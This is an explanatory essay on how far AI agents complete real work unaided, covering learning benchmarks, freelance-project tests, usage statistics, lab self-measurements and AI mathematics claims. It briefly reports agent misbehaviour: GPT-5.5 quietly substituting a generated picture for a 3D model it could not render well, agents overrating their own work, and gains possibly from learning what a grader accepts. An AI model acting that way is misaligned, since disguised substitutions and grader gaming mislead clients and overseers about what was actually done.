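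It is hard to tell whether the best gain, 25.4%, is low, because Asawa and colleagues give no scores for people doing the same tasks. Experts checked only that the tasks were realistic and learnable. Even a skilled analyst would score below 100%, by an unknown amount, because some perfect scores are unattainable. A perfect database score requires answering even the first question without looking at the database, and a perfect radio score requires reporting some channels before their transmitters have appeared.

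### Assignments that build on one another

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments, or levels, for a total of 600. An agent has to pass one level to open the next.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a public processor design. At the first level, it finds out which later bug fixes affect the chip. At the second, it uses that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings. At the third, it adapts the fixes to the old design and reruns the tests from level two. At the fourth, it checks the result for security problems. At the last level, it must write a notice to customers about faults in two chips already on sale, which means running the tests from levels two and four on an even older design.

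Other ladders depend on a user's preferences, a professional rule or a mistake the agent should not repeat. The links don't always test learning, though, because the agent's earlier files and its changes in the simulated email and office software stay available. It can sometimes pass a later level by opening the right file.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, performed best. When it could revise and resubmit once after feedback on a failed attempt, it passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Without the second attempt, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20% of the ladders. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 33.2% of the levels with the second attempt. The published results don't include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

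The 47.7% pass rate counts every level that the agent never opened as a failure. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 reached 378 levels, passed 286 of them (76%), and never reached the other 222. Passing a level also requires meeting all of its requirements, of which there are 27 on average. Someone with an independent 97% chance of meeting each requirement would pass only about 44% of levels with 27 requirements.

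Zhao, Tu and colleagues don't report how many ladders a professional would complete, which would show how much of the shortfall is due to this strict marking. People did write and review the tasks, and they checked the automatic grader on 732 requirements, where its marks matched theirs 97% of the time.

The exam has a second gap, acknowledged in its paper. The same agents were not also run with their memory wiped before each task, so the scores mix learning with existing ability. System A from the invented example could reach high levels on these ladders while learning very little. The harness, meaning the software around the model, clearly affects the scores, since DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27.3% of the levels in one harness and 10% in another. But a harness also runs tools and manages files, so the difference may not come from memory.

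### When saved lessons help

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared an independent run, in which the agent started each task with no history, with a sequential run, in which it kept its context and feedback and could write and revise skills after every task. Each of the five fields had 100 tasks, arranged roughly from easy to hard so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones.

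Sequential runs did better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks with valid answers in both runs. The average improvement was about 17%. Some of it may have come from learning what the grader would accept. On healthcare tasks that required an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%, and it seems unlikely that the model learned enough medicine in 100 tasks to explain the increase. Learning what a grader accepts is useful, but it won't help much on tasks that are graded differently.

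Guan and colleagues tested what the skill library added by running two of the models in three fields with the context and feedback but no library. The average score was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with context alone and 0.582 with context and a library. The library did not raise the average score, but it usually raised scores when an answer had to match exactly and lowered them on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

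Notes can help an agent more when they are checked against later results. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called KEEL that treats each saved claim as provisional. After every task, a checker reports which requirements the agent met, and KEEL links those results to what the agent did. It saves successful methods as skills and mistakes as lessons. KEEL marks a claim as confirmed if it works again on a later task, and hides it from the agent if the evidence contradicts it.

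KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on 166 tasks in 20 sequences from 44% to 65.7% without changing the model's weights. It did no better than a simpler skill-writing method on the first task of each sequence, when there was nothing yet to remember, but it did better at every later position. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 63.9% of tasks with only the lessons from mistakes, and on 59% with only the skills.

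KEEL also raised the average cost of a task from $0.19 to $0.80. It lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 37.3% to 28.9%, possibly because the model was worse at both writing and using notes. Fan and colleagues didn't compare KEEL with simply keeping the earlier tasks in the context, which dedicated memory systems had struggled to beat.

Tablan and colleagues tested their own company's memory product with the kind of feedback that businesses already collect. An agent attempted each of 97 simulated bank requests four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded and then wrote a note, and to 17% when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from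 24.8% to 39.7%.

The agent did improve with frozen weights, but only in a narrow way, since it met the same requests again after seeing the right answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that each model also did better when it read the other's notes. The second argument is weak, because an answer key would help another model too. Practice on some requests also did not noticeably help with new ones. Late in the first round, the agent already had notes on most of the other requests, yet on first attempts overall it did about as well as an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the requests had too little in common.

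### Whether memory outside the weights will be enough

Demis Hassabis puts continual learning among the main problems to solve before AGI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest case that it is the central one. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel argues that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compares relying on saved notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play without ever having practised. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

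The opposing view is that models will learn enough within a long context, supplemented by notes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and learning within the context could be enough.

The two sides disagree partly about how much of a job can be written down. A supplier's sizing and most of a bank's rules can be, but how to play the saxophone can't, and perhaps neither can an editor's sense of which paragraph is dull. Human memory has a similar division. Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, still got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember doing it before. An assistant with good notes and frozen weights is in nearly the opposite position, because it can have a full record of its practice,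 but the practice doesn't change its weights.

The results from 2026 partly support both sides. A model with frozen weights can learn by keeping notes. Notes raised Opus 4.6's success rate by half in Fan and colleagues' test, and GPT-6 Astra learned most of what it needed in the ARC games from notes it carried between moves. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but the testers had switched such aids off. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench*, however, achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over sequences of at most 120 problems, far less experience than an employee gets in a year.

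Poor memory doesn't explain all of those failures. The agent that gave 28 groups of patients the same estimate had relevant notes from earlier studies but didn't recognise that they applied. Training on its own experience might not have helped, because it would first have had to recognise what that experience was useful for. A better model with the same memory might have recognised that the notes applied. This supports Amodei's view, but only for work where the relevant experience still fits in the context or the notes.

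A fairer test would give people and agents the same few hundred connected jobs. Some agents would use plain context, others checked notes and others regular weight updates. If the agents with notes kept up with the people to the end, Patel's objection would be much weaker. If those agents improved for the first fifty jobs and then levelled off while the people kept improving, it would be much harder to argue that agents only need longer contexts.

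## How much of real work assistants do without direction

Researchers have tested agents on single jobs that clients once paid people to do, but nobody has yet tested people and agents on the same few hundred connected jobs. AI companies also keep records of what customers use their assistants for. Both kinds of evidence are closer to ordinary work than puzzles are, although a person still had to choose each job, write the request and decide whether the result was good enough.

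### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, have already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Each project consists of a brief, any files the work requires and the professional's finished version (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). One client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

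Three evaluators decide by majority whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The brief specifies what to produce, but the agent usually has to choose a method and judge when the work is finished, so most projects are close to the goal-only version of the shoe-shop task.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, met the standard on six projects, or 2.5% of them. Those six were worth $1,720 of the nearly $144,000 total, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, about 46% of deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupt or unusable files. Some videos were far too short, including one that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

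Scores have risen quickly since then. The July results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results come from a ranking reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Model | Ranking | Projects completed to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
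| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Gemini Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Center says the best score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast and that a percentage can't keep doubling. A score of 41.3% can double only once more.

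Some of the rise came from better conditions for the agents. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The Center doesn't report how the July models would have done under the old conditions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The conditions can't explain the whole rise, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same software.

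The July software also included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. The two agents worked without human direction, but the score doesn't show that one agent alone would have noticed its own mistakes.

A second freelancer with the same briefs wouldn't score 100% either, because that would mean matching the original professional every time. Without a second freelancer's score, it is hard to say how far 41.3% is from ordinary professional performance. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement in the first round is also weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Borderline cases are probably more common now, and Mazeika and colleagues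 expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

### Specified pieces of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller pieces of work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Other professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

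Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, with 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Two equally good professionals would each score 50% on this measure, or more if there were ties, so these models appear to match experienced people at the test's tasks.

GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the other test, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025). The type of task probably explains most of that gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The RLI's projects include architecture, animation and product design, which require an agent to use specialised software and keep many files consistent. The agents' early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data collection. In a typical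 failure, the design of a house changed from one view to another.

RLI projects also take people much longer, but that seems to matter less. In the July results, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals more time. They failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a trained musician, but took only minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. The time horizons that METR measures on software tasks therefore don't apply to this wider range of work.

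The help a model gets affects its score on both tests. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval with more background information, more reasoning and more supporting software. On RLI, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop, a difference of only two projects. Effects that small can't explain a gap of almost 70 points.

Automated judges can overstate how much work assistants complete. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on four older systems. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its pass rates for these two newer models were two to three times the human rates. GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts about five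 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another, so its scores are weaker evidence than the human comparisons.

Neither test covers everything an employee does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. RLI excludes teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent can discover that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

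### What people hand over and when they step in

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where Claude performs the task, and augmentation, where a person and Claude work on it together. The first edition classed 43% as automation and 57% as augmentation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the line between delegating a task to Claude and working through it with Claude was subtle.

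By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting that automation made up about half of chat use and 77% of use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The higher figure is weak evidence that Claude works independently, because a business that sends it ten thousand invoices has usually written detailed instructions first, and someone may check the results later.

ChatGPT's records show a similar pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that about 40% of messages asked for a piece of work, such as a draft or code, while 49% asked for information or advice. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be paying people to direct AI, or they may be more likely to think of AI for large projects.

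Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before stopping. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study. The longest turns, those beyond the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

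This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that the models could already work more independently than people let them. That is plausible, though users were also bringing more ambitious tasks and the product was improving. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the length of a turn depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

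Experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among the most experienced. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something looks wrong. At the 9% rate, a session of 20 turns would have an 85% chance of at least one interruption if interruptions were independent.

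On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic (2026) later added estimates of success to the Economic Index by having Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025. Success fell as tasks got longer, measured by the time a person would need. It reached 50% at about 3.5 hours for requests sent through other software and at about 19 hours for chats. Anthropic notes that people in a chat can divide a task into smaller steps and correct mistakes as they go. This may explain much of the difference, but people may also have brought different tasks to the chat. The estimates also don't account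 for whether Claude's work held up after the conversation ended.

### The laboratories' measures of their own research

AI companies increasingly use agents to build their next models, and two have published figures on how independently those agents work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates parts of the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude does. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to level AL4 on Anthropic's scale, at which people still supervise.

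A share like this depends on how the company divides work into tasks. Suppose a research project has nine routine experiments that take an hour each and one decision about what to study next that takes a month. An agent that led all nine experiments would lead 90% of the tasks but only a small part of the working time, and it would have no say in the project's direction.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may be too high. The RLI judge had also looked accurate on older models before it overrated new ones. The size of the error may be quite different here, because research logs aren't freelance projects. Even if the August figure were three times too high, the true share would be nearly 9%, still a large rise in six months.

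Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026. An agent can write code without deciding what the code should do, and people still review the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster:

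overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and is now ten times as fast, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. If writing code took no time at all, the whole job would be twice as fast.

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached this goal. Because the definition includes human direction, meeting it would not show that the system can choose what to investigate. The company's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes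 as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range in OpenAI's results involved human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This percentage excludes failed tasks. If 70% of all tasks in that range had succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

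Another of OpenAI's figures, 3.1 workdays, measures how much work the company hands to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) warns against reading it as the number of researchers the agents could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The same is largely true of Anthropic's index. No outsider has checked either company's figures. Doing so would require access to the agents' logs and to the researchers who stepped in.

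The closest independent evidence is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do in their jobs. None met the institute's standard for an employee. This shows that two of the strongest models available in November 2026 could still fall short of a research employer's expectations, but it doesn't refute either company, because Epoch's work isn't the same as building AI models.

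### Choice of tasks, caution and false success

People generally give an agent the work they expect it to do well, so success rates in use are hard to interpret. Suppose an office has 100 tasks, and its agent would succeed on 80% of the 40 easiest and 10% of the rest. If the staff hand over only the easy ones, the recorded success rate is 80%, although the agent could do just 38% of all the work. The office then gets a better agent that can do 90% of the easy tasks and half of the others, so the staff hand over everything. The recorded rate falls to 66%, even though the new agent can do much more of the work.

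Interruptions are an ambiguous sign of how independently an agent can work. An engineer might stop an agent from making a correct change to a customer database because a mistake there would be expensive. Another engineer might let an agent run for an hour without noticing that it misread the request in the first minute. The records would make the first agent look less independent. A company could learn more by letting a copy of an interrupted agent continue in an isolated system, then comparing its result with the one the person helped produce.

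An agent can also depart from its instructions without solving the problem. One RLI project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of the room with no surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Nobody had told it to do this, and the whole episode would count as independent work if measured by running time. But the client would have received a picture that didn't match the model, and an evaluator could discover the substitution only by opening the 3D file.

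## Single cases of open problems and independent projects

The Remote Labor Index fixed its projects before any agent tried them, so it can report how often agents succeed. Many of the best-known AI achievements of 2026 are single cases, in which a company announces that its model has proved a famous conjecture or a user describes something remarkable that came from one prompt. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the mathematical results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but single cases don't show how often AI succeeds.

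Suppose one system solves half the problems it tries and another solves one in a hundred. The first has a 97% chance of solving at least one problem out of five, and the second has a 95% chance of solving at least one out of 300. If both developers announce only a success and not the number of attempts, nobody else can tell which system is better.

It therefore helps to ask who chose the problem, who supplied the method, how many attempts there were, what they cost and who checked the result. Skipping the last question can lead to false claims. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the main database of Erdős problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and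 Weil deleted it.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints about evidence from single cases. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom built a test that avoids most of these problems.

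Bloom's database listed 652 unsolved problems in August 2026. Many were obscure, and some obscure problems had turned out to be easy. He picked 68 that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. An agent gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works offline with a library of 476,000 older papers and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checker also confirms that the agent has proved the given statement without changing a definition or assuming the answer.

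A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the two solutions, both significant results, at $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which it reports separately. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five, including all six attempts at one of them. It also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and never succeeded. An average success rate would not describe either group, and the same model would probably have failed to solve most of the other 56 even with many more attempts.

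One of the five is a problem from 1931, when Erdős was 18, that he called "perhaps my first serious problem". The task is to choose n weights, each a whole number of grams, so that every possible selection has a different total and the heaviest weight is as light as possible. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on work, and the heaviest is then half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the heaviest could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best published construction had reached about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if there are enough weights. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405, too much to count towards the official score.

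An open problem has no complete published solution to copy, so these results can't be simple recall, but they could still come from combining known techniques, as the itinerary for Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona combined two standard weekends. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts will need time to judge how much is new. On a first look, they think Astra's six solutions to one problem contain three distinct arguments, which is some evidence that the model wasn't just reproducing one argument it partly remembered.

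The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because an agent can find a correct proof but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. When another OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture in May, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the proof relied on.

The five solutions are also no longer the state of the art. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, and credits many of the solutions to a single release by OpenAI.

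### What OpenAI announced

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it also published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. This is easy to prove if the network can be drawn flat without crossings, because each line then borders two regions, and the borders of the regions serve as the loops. It is hard to prove for networks that can't be drawn this way.

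The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 copies of the model worked in parallel for just under an hour. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, which would show how much the model had taken from earlier work. In its published prompt, OpenAI defined the terms and asked for a complete resolution. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* adds that OpenAI also told the model not to give up and timed the proof to the product's release. Because the proof served as a launch demonstration, OpenAI had a strong reason to choose a success.

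In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten more problems. It said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Failures can account for most of the spending, as they did for Epoch AI, where they used up nearly all of its $20,000.

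The most famous claim followed on September 8 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's agents produced a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow.

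*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff directed the work. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, they set agents on all the open ones and on some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a proof that they don't. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens.

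The agents seem to have found the argument themselves, but people decided which problem to pursue, when to drop the others and which findings to share. In a company's research department, a manager would make those decisions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) treats the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. That view fits OpenAI's account better than the idea that AI solved the problem alone does.

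The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI on related equations and had kept drafts in Codex. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, and that the two teams' proofs differed significantly. At first, it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

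On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. This time it also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which suggests a success rate of very roughly 9%. The estimate is loose because one group may settle several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the method the company supplied.

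### How far mathematicians have checked the proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Mathematicians could not have read all 722 papers closely in a day, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

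A Lean check removes most doubts about individual steps, but people still have to confirm that the code states the real problem and that any written proof published with it makes the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that some claims in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper are stronger than what the code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Clay institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review.

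A second prize problem is to find a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of it by proving that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on November 10 that it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. The committee said it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

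Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that this proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that the physicist Edward Witten believes ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. This bears on whether the model solved an unfamiliar problem, because on Witten's view it completed a very long and difficult programme that a person had already designed. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

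The division of labour is clearest in a result from November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

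The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its library signed a certificate that the statement and the proof were correct. This is better evidence than the report in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published on November 25, that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement. Buckmaster and Alpöge also claimed on November 20 to have solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force. Nobody can fully check that claim until they release a file of numerical data it depends on.

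### Two research questions without an answer key

Agents did much worse on two questions in AI research whose answers no program could check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings it could not look up or remember. The researchers who wrote those papers posed the questions without hinting at a promising approach. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing power for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed its paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

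Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

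The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early. In one project, the agent looked for a way to detect that the data a model receives has changed from the kind it was built for. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the other project, on the characters that language models can adopt, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

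Both agents had enough time and money, since each left more than half of its model budget unspent. They could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. An experienced researcher might have recognised which objection was fatal, but the AI reviews listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones.

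Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors who reviewed them knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected for that alone. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software failed in much the same way. Newer models may do better. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days that the AI had. Still, the results show that an agent can do all the technical work of a research project without making much progress on its question.

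### From one prompt to a business

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of projects before its release in November. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six working games on its first try.

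He also asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issue, drew up prices and a marketing plan, and asked whether it could start sending requests for public records. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

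He stopped it there, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value. Some of the systems the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. The plan was never tested with customers, so the trial shows that Fable could find and plan a plausible business, but not that it could run one.

Fable's weaknesses were mostly in judgment. When Mollick asked for a fun website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game in which the visitor rang bells. Fable fixed each fault within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't find any of them itself.

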